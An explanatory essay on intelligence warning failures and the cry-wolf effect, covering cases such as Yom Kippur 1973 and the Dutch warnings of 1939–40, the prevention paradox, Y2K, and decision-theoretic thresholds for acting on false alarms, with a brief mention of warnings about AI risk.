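# Warning failures and the cry-wolf effect: how false alarms and costly mobilizations delay action on real threats

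## What a warning is and where it can fail

A warning failure occurs when a government or other organization suffers an attack or disaster that it had evidence of beforehand but had not prepared for. Historians and political scientists have studied warning failures mostly through surprise attacks, such as Germany's on the Soviet Union and Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Egypt's and Syria's on Israel in 1973. One common explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because they believe earlier alarms were false. Another is that analysts hold an assumption so firmly that they explain away each new sign of a threat. Governments also make the opposite errors, when they mistake harmless events for signs of an attack or provoke one by preparing for it. The same difficulty arises whenever people must decide whether to pay for precautions on uncertain evidence,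 as with hurricane evacuations and the dangers of advanced AI.

Minutes before midnight on 5 October 1973, in London, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for Israel, told the head of the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) that Egypt and Syria planned to attack the next day, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*. A telephone call woke the prime minister, Golda Meir, with the news at 03:50, Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* reports. The regular army was already at its highest state of alert. But the cabinet had not called up the reserves, which made up 80 per cent of the ground forces, as The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War* notes. Ministers and generals spent part of the morning arguing over how many reservists to call. The attack began shortly before two in the afternoon, as Meir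 (1973) told the country that evening in *The Yom Kippur War*.

Meir received a *warning* by telephone. A warning is a judgment, passed to someone who can act on it, that a specified harm may be coming. An *alert* is an ordered state of heightened readiness of forces already in place. *Mobilization* means calling up reserves or stopping normal activity to prepare for an attack, and a country pays for it whether or not the attack comes. On 5 October Israel had ordered an alert but not a mobilization. An *indicator* is an observable event that one would expect if an enemy were preparing to attack. Israel had several. The Soviet Union had begun flying its officers and their families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 October, and two Egyptian divisions had moved from the Cairo area to the front that week.

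### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is a judgment that an attack is likely, while tactical warning is notice that it is coming here and now. In *Strategic Warning*, an article drawn from her training handbook for American warning analysts, Grabo argued that experience often shows the evidence getting worse as an attack approaches. People tend to assume that it gets better, and therefore that the last warning will be the surest.

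Grabo reasoned from what an army has to do before it attacks. Large troop deployments and the movement of supplies begin weeks or months ahead, and an enemy can almost never hide them entirely. Once they are finished, he can attack more or less when he likes. The remaining steps are small: staff conferences, issuing ammunition, final orders, and a night march to the jumping-off positions. An observer may even see a lull. She therefore ranked the questions by how far analysts can trust their answers. They have a good chance of judging correctly whether the enemy is preparing to attack. They can say with less confidence that he has completed his preparations, with less still when he will complete them, and with the least confidence when he will strike.

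In 1945, the Japanese army in Manchuria watched the Soviet buildup for about seven months. It correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack and that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August, but it had no immediate notice of the attack, which came at about midnight on 8–9 August. In 1973, by contrast, Israel's leaders had doubted that war was likely before a message arrived that named the day and both fronts. The message, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gave the time of the attack as "towards evening", some hours later than it began.

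### The chain from evidence to action

Six links connect an enemy's preparations to a useful response: collection, analysis, communication, belief, decision and action. A break in any one is enough for a surprise. The list combines two accounts. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses a chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, which runs from the enemy's action through its observation and interpretation to a decision and its outcome. Erik Dahl, whose book on surprise attacks Burkett (2017) reviewed, lists collection, analysis, dissemination and leaders' willingness to accept what they hear.

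Collection failed before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. The United States had gathered too little intelligence on North Korea, which Grabo attributed mainly to disbelief that an attack would come. Analysis failed in 1962, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba. Gomez (2025) points out in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* that the same estimate advised continued surveillance in case that judgment was wrong, and that American intelligence then found the missiles.

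*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) gives an example of a failure in communication. American agencies knew by the summer of 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party. An FBI agent called the committee's switchboard that September, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. When he later reached an employee, the employee doubted that he was really from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 DNC emails.

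A warning can fail because its recipients do not believe it. In early 2022, the United States gave France and Germany timely, detailed warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, but neither government was convinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Ikani attributes much of this disbelief to US errors over Iraq two decades earlier, which had damaged American credibility.

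A leader can also believe a warning but fail to decide what to do. The Obama administration accepted in 2016 that Russia was interfering in the election, but a Senate committee later found that officials had debated courses of action without really taking one. A decision can also come too late to carry out. Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, but on 6 October 1973 it had about ten hours' warning.

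Breaks in the first three links are failures of intelligence, and breaks in the last three are failures to respond. The two are unusually easy to tell apart in the case of May 1940. A well-placed German officer gave the Dutch a week's notice of the German attack, after earlier dates had passed without one, and the Dutch did not even alert their forces. The Belgians had also received repeated warnings but ordered a general alert.

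Not everyone accepts this division. Gomez finds no agreed definition of "intelligence failure" in the literature and objects that journalists and politicians apply the term to cases where intelligence was right and policymakers ignored it. A 1990 American estimate, for example, predicted the violent break-up of Yugoslavia but had no apparent effect on policy. Dahl argues instead that if leaders reject a warning, it lacked clarity or precision, and he counts the failure against intelligence. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, thinks intelligence and policy failures cannot be separated, because analysis and decision affect each other. Korea supports his view, since disbelief there had left intelligence collection short of resources. But even when causes interact, we can still ask which step failed in a particular case, and the answer matters for deciding what to fix, since better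 spies would not have helped the Dutch.

### Signal and noise

The best-known account of why analysts miss available evidence of a threat is *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962). Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, asked why the United States was unprepared for the attack even though American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes. She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A *signal* is evidence that points to the real threat, and *noise* is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She argued that signals of the attack had been present but noise hid them.

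Analysts cannot tell at the time which reports are signs of a coming attack. Suppose they put the chance of an attack this month at 5 per cent, and then see troops moving to the border. Such movements occur before nine attacks in ten, but they also occur in three out of ten months without an attack, because armies hold exercises. The sighting should therefore raise the analysts' estimate to only about 14 per cent, which means that about six times in seven no attack will follow. After an attack, an investigator who already knows the outcome picks out the troop movement from the files, drops the reports that pointed elsewhere, and wonders how anyone could have missed it.

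How analysts interpret warning signs depends heavily on what they already expect. In June 1950, observers saw some of North Korea's final preparations but took them for exercises, because they had not already judged an attack likely. An enemy can also add misleading signals, as Egypt did when it publicly announced the release of 20,000 reservists shortly before it attacked in 1973.

### Four outcomes, and what they leave out

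If one asks only whether there was a warning and whether an attack was really coming, there are four possible results.

| | An attack was coming | No attack was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct silence |

A warning that nobody heeded in time counts as a miss, because the victim is as unprepared as if there had been no warning. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that did not exist, whether or not anyone acted on it.

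Correct silence leaves almost nothing to study, and it is by far the most common result, so a simple count of right answers is a poor measure of skill. Betts repeats a story about a man who served in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers came to him with predictions of war, and every year he denied them. He said he had been wrong only twice. The top row of the table presents another problem, since a warning that leads the attacker to call off the attack can look exactly like a false alarm.

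Ikani objects to reducing a warning to success or failure. She grades it separately on analysis, process (whether it reached the right people) and politics (whether they were receptive), using five grades from complete failure to full success. She rates the warnings about Russian hacking in 2015–16 a full success in analysis, a significant failure in process and something in between in politics. For the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, she finds moderate analysis, a near success in process and a significant failure in politics, where colleagues dismissed the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers as "Russia hawks". The American warning about Ukraine in 2022 counts as a success even though Russia invaded, because decision-makers in Washington received it in time and believed it.

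These grades are more useful than a bare verdict, mostly because they help a reformer avoid trying to fix what worked. They are still one scholar's reading of the record, and the labels need careful reading. Ikani attributes the dismissal of the Crimea warnings partly to "cry-wolf syndrome", but her evidence concerns the two ministers' reputation and the energy ties of several member states. She does not identify any earlier warnings from the ministers that had proved false.

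### Whether surprise is inevitable

Betts thought that no reform could end surprise, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow one disaster lapse before the next. He blamed the major failures more on leaders' psychology than on analysts missing data, and he thought the usual remedies created new problems while solving old ones. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he wanted policymakers to accept that disasters will occasionally happen. Michael Handel, who wrote on the surprise of 1973, was about as pessimistic.

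Dahl disagrees with the pessimists, starting with Wohlstetter. According to Burkett, he argues that the problem at Pearl Harbor was more a shortage of specific intelligence about the attack than a difficulty in sorting signals from noise. Northridge lends him some support in *Pearl Harbor*, writing that the American defence establishment had no suspicion that the Japanese fleet was there. Dahl says much the same of 11 September 2001, when strategic warning existed but the detail needed to act on it did not. He also looks at successes, which the pessimists mostly leave out, and lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012.

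That list is less decisive than it looks, because a plot can fail without any warning, and a handful of conspirators is a different problem from an army that sits on the border for months. The main question is whether more specific intelligence would change what leaders do, and the record is mixed. In October 1973, Marwan gave his report a 99 per cent chance of being right, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, and within hours the government was calling up reserves. But when French intelligence advised firmly on 9 May 1940 that the Germans would attack the next day, the authorities seem to have ignored it. Specific intelligence helps, sometimes a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee action, and Grabo's work suggests that it often won't arrive. Betts is probably right about surprise in general, but that doesn't make any particular surprise unavoidable.

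Copple describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" and were no closer to agreement after more than 90 minutes. She objects that planners treat the phrase as a promise of certainty and build plans that cannot start without it. Waiting for such a warning is itself a decision to bet that clear evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

The Soviet Union and its allies had largely completed their deployments by 1 August 1968, and American intelligence analysts reported that the forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia. The analysts relaxed when Moscow reached a shaky political agreement with the Czechoslovak leaders, but the forces stayed in place and grew. Grabo criticizes the analysts for putting off a judgment on whether an invasion would come, apparently in the hope of clearer evidence. The Soviet Union invaded on the night of 20 August.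 The economist Thomas Schelling had already written, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, that people hold back until they feel certain that the moment has come, and by then they have usually missed it (passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Copple wants commanders to plan for ambiguous warning instead, and to act on an adversary's posture and readiness. She does not estimate what that would cost. Some ambiguous warnings come to nothing, so a government that acts on all of them will eventually call up its reserves for an attack that never comes.

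## False alarms, averted attacks and postponed attacks

When an expected attack doesn't arrive, there are four possible explanations: there was no threat, the precautions deterred the attacker or blunted the attack, the attacker postponed it, or he was bluffing or holding an exercise. People usually call the warning a false alarm whichever explanation is true.

A warning that is not followed by an attack is a false alarm only if there was never a threat. This matters because people judge a source by its record. If there was no threat, the source was wrong and deserves less trust, but a source that warned of an attack that was then postponed was right at the time and may well be right again.

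For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date. Most of these were probably false alarms, and Grabo thought that North Korean or Soviet intelligence might have planted them. Averted attacks are harder to identify. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a government can rarely prove that a warning saved it, because nobody notices a non-event. A large mobilization may deter an undecided enemy, but the enemy seldom announces a change of plan. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether Egypt planned to attack Israel in May 1973.

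Bluffs are also hard to classify. A state may mass troops to win concessions and keep an attack as a last resort, so a bluff can turn into an attack, depending partly on how the other side responds. A routine exercise comes closest to a false alarm, since nobody intended any harm, but the analysts who reported it still saw real troops moving and were wrong only about the purpose. A state can also use the label of an exercise to hide its preparations, as the Soviet Union did in 1968 when it called its mobilization against Czechoslovakia a "rear services" exercise.

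### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, used "prevention paradox" to describe a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person who takes part. Many people now use the term instead for the tendency of a successful precaution to look unnecessary afterwards.

Suppose that 90,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of a disease and another 10,000 have a 5 per cent chance. The low-risk group will produce 900 cases and the high-risk group 500. A change of diet that halves everyone's risk prevents 700 cases, most of them in the low-risk group. But each low-risk person's chance falls only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and they may reasonably wonder whether the change was worth the effort. Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* therefore contrasts protecting the people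 at highest risk with tackling the causes of disease across the whole population.

Rose's paradox doesn't require anyone to misunderstand anything, because the benefit to each person really is small. The newer meaning, which is the one that matters for warnings, concerns a mistake made in hindsight, when people see that little harm occurred and forget that the precaution may be the reason. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* (2020) illustrates the shift by applying Rose's term to the way people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden.

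### How much a quiet outcome should change our minds

When no attack follows a warning, how much that should count against the warning depends on how likely the precautions were to stop a real attack. Suppose intelligence analysts find signs of a plan to attack and think it is 50 per cent likely to be real. The government takes precautions that would stop a real attack 60 per cent of the time, and no attack occurs.

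If 50 of 100 such alarms involve a real plan and precautions stop 30 of those attacks, the other 20 go ahead. No attack follows the remaining 50 alarms because there was no plan. That makes 80 alarms with no attack, of which 30, or 37.5 per cent, involved a real plan. When no attack follows an alarm, the analysts should therefore be only a little less confident than before that the plan was real.

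If the precautions instead stopped only 5 per cent of real attacks, they would stop 2.5 of the 50. There would then be 52.5 cases without an attack, and just under 5 per cent of those would have involved a real plan. The absence of an attack would therefore justify concluding that there was probably no plan.

In general, let *p* be the probability that the plan was real before anyone knew the outcome, and *q* the probability that a real plan would still have ended quietly. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the plan was real is

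*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that an imaginary plan is never followed by an attack. It also works for postponed attacks, because *q* covers every way a real plan can produce no attack by the expected date.

### Whether "we averted it" can excuse any alarm

When no attack follows an alarm, whoever raised it can say that the alarm averted one. If every such case counts as a success, no alarm can ever be judged false.

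A quiet outcome after a precaution can never make it more likely that the threat was real. At best, if the precaution was certain to work, the probability stays the same. Someone who says that an alert prevented a war has to explain how it would have stopped one and why it was likely to. If they give the same explanation after ten weak precautions and ten quiet outcomes, we should stop believing them.

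Better evidence can settle some cases. The adversary's documents may show whether he had a plan and why he dropped it, though they usually appear years later, and an undecided leader may have left nothing clear. If some people took the precaution and others did not, we can compare what happened to them. It also helps if officials write down in advance what they expect to happen without the precaution and what they expect to see if it is working, so that they can't later adjust the story to fit the outcome.

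### The year-2000 computer problem

The year-2000 problem (Y2K) is a hard case because both sides can point to evidence of this kind. Much older software stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Programmers could set a test machine's clock forward and watch the program fail. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between 300 and 600 billion dollars worldwide. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

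Some errors still occurred. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them wrongly received low-risk results in screening for Down's syndrome. This shows that the fault was real and could do harm, but not that the world needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars fixing it.

The main argument against the spending is that countries and organizations that did little had few serious problems. Italy made a much smaller effort than the United States and had few serious failures. Many small American businesses did nothing, and fewer than a third of American schools had finished repairing their critical systems by September 1999, yet neither group suffered a wave of breakdowns. The economist John Quiggin thought in 2005 that much of the repair work had been unnecessary. Waiting to fix whatever breaks can be cheaper when nobody's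 safety depends on the system.

But these countries and firms had some protection, which makes them a flawed comparison group. They often bought software from the same suppliers as everyone else, so they received repairs that more worried customers had demanded. Those that started late could copy methods others had worked out. Some also relied less on computers and had less to lose.

Whether the Y2K work was needed probably depends on the system. Banks and government agencies had large, old programs full of dates, and tests had shown that many would fail, so the repairs there probably prevented serious trouble. The experience of those who did nothing suggests that much of the checking was unnecessary for small shops' computers and for most of the chips inside lifts and factory machines.

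### Sas, Oster and the moving date

The German attack in the west in 1940 is an unusually clear case of postponement because the attacker's orders survive. Major Bert Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, was a close friend of Colonel Hans Oster, a senior officer in German military intelligence who hated Hitler. In late June 1939, Sas had reported that Germany would probably attack Poland in early September, and it did.

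On 7 November, Oster told Sas that Germany would attack in the west on the 12th. Sas took the night train to The Hague and swore to the prime minister, two other ministers and the commander-in-chief that the date was right. They replied that they didn't believe a word of it, according to Tigchelaar's *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster* (2005).

The government took precautions anyway, perhaps because a British source had sent the same warning. On 9 November it cancelled all leave and recalled about 40,000 soldiers. *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken* reports that the defence minister ordered the flooding of more than 5,000 hectares in front of a defensive line, which forced about 2,000 people to leave their homes and the government to buy their livestock. No attack came on 12 November.

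On 7 November, the day before Sas spoke to the ministers, Hitler had postponed the attack. Keitel (1939), head of the German high command, signed the order, and he or his operations chief, Alfred Jodl, signed the later ones. Prosecutors used the orders as evidence at Nuremberg.

| Date of order | Earliest date for the attack | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1939 | Three days later than planned | Weather and railways |
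| 9 November | 19 November | Weather |
| 13 November | 22 November | Weather |
| 16 November | 26 November | Weather |
| 20 November | 3 December | Weather |
| 27 November | 9 December | None |
| 4 December | 11 December | None |
| 6 December | 17 December | None |
| 12 December | 1 January 1940 | None |
| 27 December | 9 January | Weather |
| 11 January 1940 | 17 January | (Date fixed) |
| 13 January | Probably 20 January | Weather |
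| 9 May | 10 May | (Date fixed) |

These are only the orders in the Nuremberg file. Grabo gives a total of 29 postponements, many of them at the last minute.

The orders also help to test whether an offer of mediation delayed the attack. The Dutch queen and the Belgian king sent the offer to Germany, Britain and France on the afternoon of 7 November. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch foreign minister, suggested in *The Gathering Storm*, a chapter of his memoirs, that it might at least have delayed the attack. He had some reason to think so, because on the evening of the 11th a visibly relieved German envoy had shown him a telegram saying that Berlin was considering the offer. But Keitel's order of 7 November mentions only the weather and the railways, and Hitler kept postponing the attack for weeks after Germany had rejected the offer. The order may not list every motive, but the weather explains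 the delays well enough without the offer.

By 13 November, Tigchelaar writes, Sas's credibility had fallen to zero. At Christmas Sas learned that the commander-in-chief, General Reynders, meant to recall him from Berlin. In January a German aircraft carrying plans for the attack made a forced landing in Belgium. Reynders thought the plans were a trick, and Sas made no impression when he confirmed they were genuine.

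But officials had begun to distrust Sas before the missed date, so it can't be the whole explanation. In September he had reported that Oster had asked him to join a plot against Hitler, and the general staff began to suspect that the Germans were using him to spread false information. A retired general had dismissed his reports as worthless panic. Reynders was angry with him for going directly to ministers. Meyers recounts in *Majoor Sas en de struisvogels* that the heads of military intelligence thought he was overwrought. When no attack came on Sunday 12 November, it reinforced the distrust many of these officials already felt.

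On 3 April 1940 Sas reported that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway, which it did on 9 April. The warning did little to restore his standing. His telegram with the details went missing before Van Kleffens saw it.

On 7 May, Jodl told the German services that Hitler would now set the date of the attack at noon the day before. Around midday on the 9th, Oster told Sas that the attack would come the next morning. Oster checked again that evening and found that nobody had issued a counter-order. Sas telephoned The Hague on an open line, and a senior intelligence officer rang back to check the message.

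The evidence that Sas lost his credibility is much stronger than the evidence that the earlier alarms left the Dutch army unready. Grabo says that the Dutch failed to alert their forces, but Dutch accounts disagree. Van Kleffens writes that the government received a reliable report on 4 May of an invasion within days, and took such extensive measures that German attachés asked what they were for. According to *Lesson of Holland*, a newspaper report from June 1940, the Dutch called all men to their stations on 8 May. Van Kleffens was defending his own record, but the historian Wouter Linmans also rejects the idea that the war took the country by surprise, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Wouter Linmans* (2021).

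### Why timing is the hardest thing to predict

Grabo argued that the date of an attack is hard to predict partly because it is the easiest part of a plan to change. Even a perfect spy can report only the date that is currently planned. A commander can send waiting troops forward or hold them back with a few hours' notice. The German timetable of November 1939, for example, allowed Hitler to stop the attack as late as 11 p.m. the night before. A commander may be waiting for supplies, good weather or the result of negotiations, or he may move the date because he thinks the enemy has learned it.

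Grabo cites figures on 162 operations with a set date from Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent early and 51 per cent on time. If we take those figures as a rough guide, a Dutch official who was 80 per cent sure of Oster's plan on 8 November would have been wrong to dismiss it after the 12th passed without an attack, and should still have been about 64 per cent sure of it.

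Further quiet dates should have lowered his confidence, but by less than if each date had been an independent test, because one cold, wet winter could prevent an attack on all of them. Five independent quiet dates would have reduced 80 per cent to about 6 per cent. An official who kept the weather in mind would have become less sure when the Germans were coming but stayed fairly sure that they were. Whaley found that more false alerts made surprise more likely, and complained that excellent sources such as Oster had received "undeserved black marks" shortly before their final warnings.

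Analysts can also misread a delay when they have no date for the attack. In October 1950, as American and allied forces drove north through Korea, China did not intervene when American analysts thought intervention would be most effective, and they became steadily more confident that it had missed its chance. In the week before the first contact with Chinese troops, the national warning committee reported that it was increasingly probable that China had decided to stay out. Grabo admitted that even afterwards she could not prove why the Chinese had waited.

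She advised warning that an attack is probable and staying alert while the enemy's forces remain in place. This is hard to sustain. In the first week of October 1969, American analysts forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, and they repeated the forecast for eight weeks. They then dropped it, though they still thought it was right, because their readers had begun to question it and it was losing its effect. They renewed the warning in January, when the preparations intensified, and the offensive came in the middle of February.

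## How many false alarms are worth accepting

A government that can't tell real warnings from false ones can still work out how many false alarms are worth accepting, based on what a precaution costs, how much harm it prevents and how likely the attack is.

### The action threshold

Suppose an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C*, whether or not the attack comes, and prevents a fraction *e* of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the government pays for the precaution and still suffers whatever harm it fails to prevent. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

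*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If *C* is 1, *L* is 100 and the precaution works perfectly, the threshold is 1 per cent. A government that acted on 100 alarms, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, would spend 100 on precautions and on average avoid one loss of 100, so it can accept up to 99 false alarms for each real attack. If the precaution prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 2 per cent and the government could accept up to 49 false alarms for each real attack.

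These limits apply to the weakest alarm worth acting on. Other alarms rest on better evidence, so a sensible warning system should average fewer than 99 false alarms for each correct one.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. When six villagers answer the boy's call, each loses an hour's work worth 10 dollars, for a total of 60 dollars. A wolf that takes three sheep worth 200 dollars each costs them 600 dollars. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. As many as nine in ten of his calls could be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms.

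### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Suppose an enemy attacks in one week out of 500, on average. A watchman detects 90 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks. In 5,000 weeks there will be about ten attacks. He will detect about nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one in twelve of his alarms will be real.

McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, similarly describes a drug test that catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 2 per cent of employees use drugs, only 28 per cent of those who test positive are users. He wants intelligence agencies to explain to policymakers that a search for rare attackers will inevitably produce many false alarms.

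If the action threshold is 1 per cent, the village should still answer the watchman, since about 8 per cent of his alarms are real. If each response counts as a loss of 1 and each unanswered attack as a loss of 100, then over 5,000 weeks the village would lose 209 by answering him (109 responses and one missed attack) and 1,000 by ignoring him.

Averted attacks would make his record look even worse. If the villagers' response deters half of the attackers he detects, an attack will follow only about one alarm in 24.

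### What happens when the watchman is stricter

Villagers who are tired of false alarms may tell the watchman to wait for stronger evidence before raising the alarm. He will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, because his eyesight hasn't improved. The table shows the results over 5,000 weeks for a watchman of constant skill. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in quiet weeks, and one with the same width but a higher average in weeks with an attack.

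| Evidence he demands | Attacks detected, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost if each attack costs 100 | Total cost if each attack costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9.8 | 499 | 2% | 529 | 511 |
| Moderate | 9 | 100 | 8% | 209 | 119 |
| Strong | 7 | 12 | 36% | 319 | 49 |
| (Village ignores him) | – | – | – | 1,000 | 100 |

The watchman seems much more reliable with the strong standard. But he misses two more attacks, and if the village loses 100 in each, it loses 200 to save about 89 on responses.

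American tornado forecasters made a similar trade. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that they gave advance warning of about two-thirds of tornadoes in 2008–11 but only about half in 2013–16. A smaller share of their warnings proved false, and their skill at telling tornadoes from harmless storms hadn't changed. Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, probably because of calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011. They estimated that each percentage-point drop in the share of false warnings came with a drop of about two points in the share of tornadoes detected.

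Forecasters had also started issuing shorter warnings, which explains part of the drop. But severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, hardly changed in 2012. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak, so counting all misses equally overstates how much protection the public lost.

### Whether an unfulfilled warning is a mistake

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, argues that warnings about unlikely disasters should usually not come true. If a disaster would be 100 times worse than the precaution against it, people need to hear about it while its probability is still low, so even someone who judges such risks correctly will nearly always see nothing happen. Grace worries that people who see real dangers keep quiet about them because others treat a single warning that doesn't come true as a disgrace. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5%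 Chance of Wolf* makes much the same argument through the story of a boy whose neighbours hear "5 per cent" as "there is a wolf".

Grace admits that this could excuse an alarmist indefinitely. One quiet outcome is weak evidence against someone who warned of a 5 per cent chance, but a long run of them is strong evidence. If his estimates were right and the cases were independent, the chance of 20 quiet outcomes in a row would be 36 per cent, and the chance of 60 would be only 5 per cent. For warnings at 1 per cent, it would take about 300 quiet outcomes to provide equally strong evidence against him. Few people issue that many warnings, which is a good reason to adopt Grace's proposal to score the predictions of whole movements as well as individuals.

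Earlier and later warnings also aren't comparable if the danger grows between them. In an example from *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a drug user keeps raising his dose, and someone warns him each time that it might not be safe. He survives 250 mg and 500 mg, calls that person a fraud, and dies at 1,000 mg. Surviving 500 mg was good evidence that 500 mg was safe for him, but much weaker evidence that twice as much would be.

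### When the watchman and the villagers have different stakes

One of Grace's readers replied that the people who raise an alarm and the people who answer it may have different amounts to lose. A wolf might harm the shepherd 100 times as much as an alarm does, but harm his neighbours only ten times as much. He should then raise the alarm when the chance of a wolf is above 1 per cent, while they should respond only when it is above 10 per cent. If he keeps raising the alarm when the chance is below 10 per cent, they will eventually stay at home when there is a wolf.

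The watchman who demands moderate evidence is in this position, because about 8 per cent of his alarms are real. He is right to raise them, but neighbours with a ratio of one to ten are still right not to respond. Over 5,000 weeks, their total loss would be 119 if they answered him and 100 if they ignored him. They can ignore him without thinking that he is lying or has misjudged the danger. If they had known his record from the start, they would have ignored his first alarm too, so their inaction isn't necessarily a cry-wolf effect. A comment under *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* compares such alarms to car alarms, which everyone ignores because they go off so easily.

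This reply weakens Grace's argument as advice to watchmen, but not as a way of judging them. The watchman would do better to demand strong evidence before raising the alarm, even though he would then miss three attacks in ten. His neighbours would respond, and his total loss would be 319 instead of the 1,000 he suffers when nobody comes. He could also offer to pay them for answering weaker alarms, since he has more to gain from their help.

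### When today's alarm affects tomorrow's response

The basic formula leaves out the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith added it by assuming that more people respond when the forecaster sets a higher threshold for warnings, because fewer warnings then prove false.

In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, the precaution costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. A forecaster who warns whenever the probability is at least 1 per cent will warn of nearly every disaster, but only 1 per cent of people will respond. With a threshold of 99 per cent, nearly everyone will respond, but the forecaster will warn of very few disasters. At a threshold *w*, warnings cover 1 − *w*² of the expected losses and a share *w* of people respond, so the warnings prevent *w*(1 − *w*²) of the losses. They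 prevent the most when *w* is about 58 per cent.

That is a very strong cry-wolf effect, so Roulston and Smith also tried weaker ones. They set the share of people who respond equal to *w* raised to a power λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. When λ is zero, everyone always responds and the best threshold is *C*/*L*. When λ is 0.2, about 40 per cent respond if the threshold is 1 per cent, and about 79 per cent if it is 30 per cent. For a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is then about 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and moving to it cuts the total expected cost by more than half.

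A higher threshold helps much less, saving under 5 per cent, when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare. People then respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give. Surprise attacks probably resemble these cases more than ordinary bad weather does, so governments have little reason, based on this model, to expect a higher threshold to solve the problem.

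Roulston and Smith point out that the British Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reached 60 per cent, a threshold that would be hard to justify if everyone responded to warnings. But they chose their response curve for convenience and admitted that people's actual response was poorly understood. Researchers still disagree about how strong the cry-wolf effect is, or whether it exists.

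Even without knowing the curve, we can work out what share of the watchman's alarms the villagers must answer for moderate evidence to remain the better standard. Suppose each attack causes a loss of 100 and the whole village would respond if he demanded strong evidence. The villagers must then answer at least 86 per cent of his alarms. If they answer fewer, he should wait for strong evidence.

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a society whose trust in warnings rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a miss. Even when precautions were free, the forecaster did best by avoiding weak warnings, because each false alarm left people less prepared for later floods. Trust made less difference where floods were frequent, since forecasters had many chances to regain it. The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust,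 so its results show what would follow from a cry-wolf effect but not whether one exists.

Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state the probability and let people apply their own thresholds, rather than choose one for everybody. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this on 240 students, who each played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student chose between paying a fixed cost (25 or 75 tokens) and risking the loss of 100. Different groups saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation, both, or neither.

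In a game played by students, recommendations worked better than probabilities when the best choice in a round was also the best on average across all rounds. Probabilities were better at persuading students to choose differently when the odds in a particular round justified it, partly because false alarms damaged trust in recommendations more than trust in probabilities. Giving students both captured most of the benefits. However, losses in the game occurred half the time, and students may handle a probability of 50 per cent better than a minister handles one of 2 per cent.

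### Where the formula breaks down

The formula requires a probability, but no government has thousands of weeks of comparable records to estimate one from. If the enemy actually attacks once in 5,000 weeks, fewer than one in 100 of the watchman's alarms are real, and a village with a threshold of 1 per cent should ignore him.

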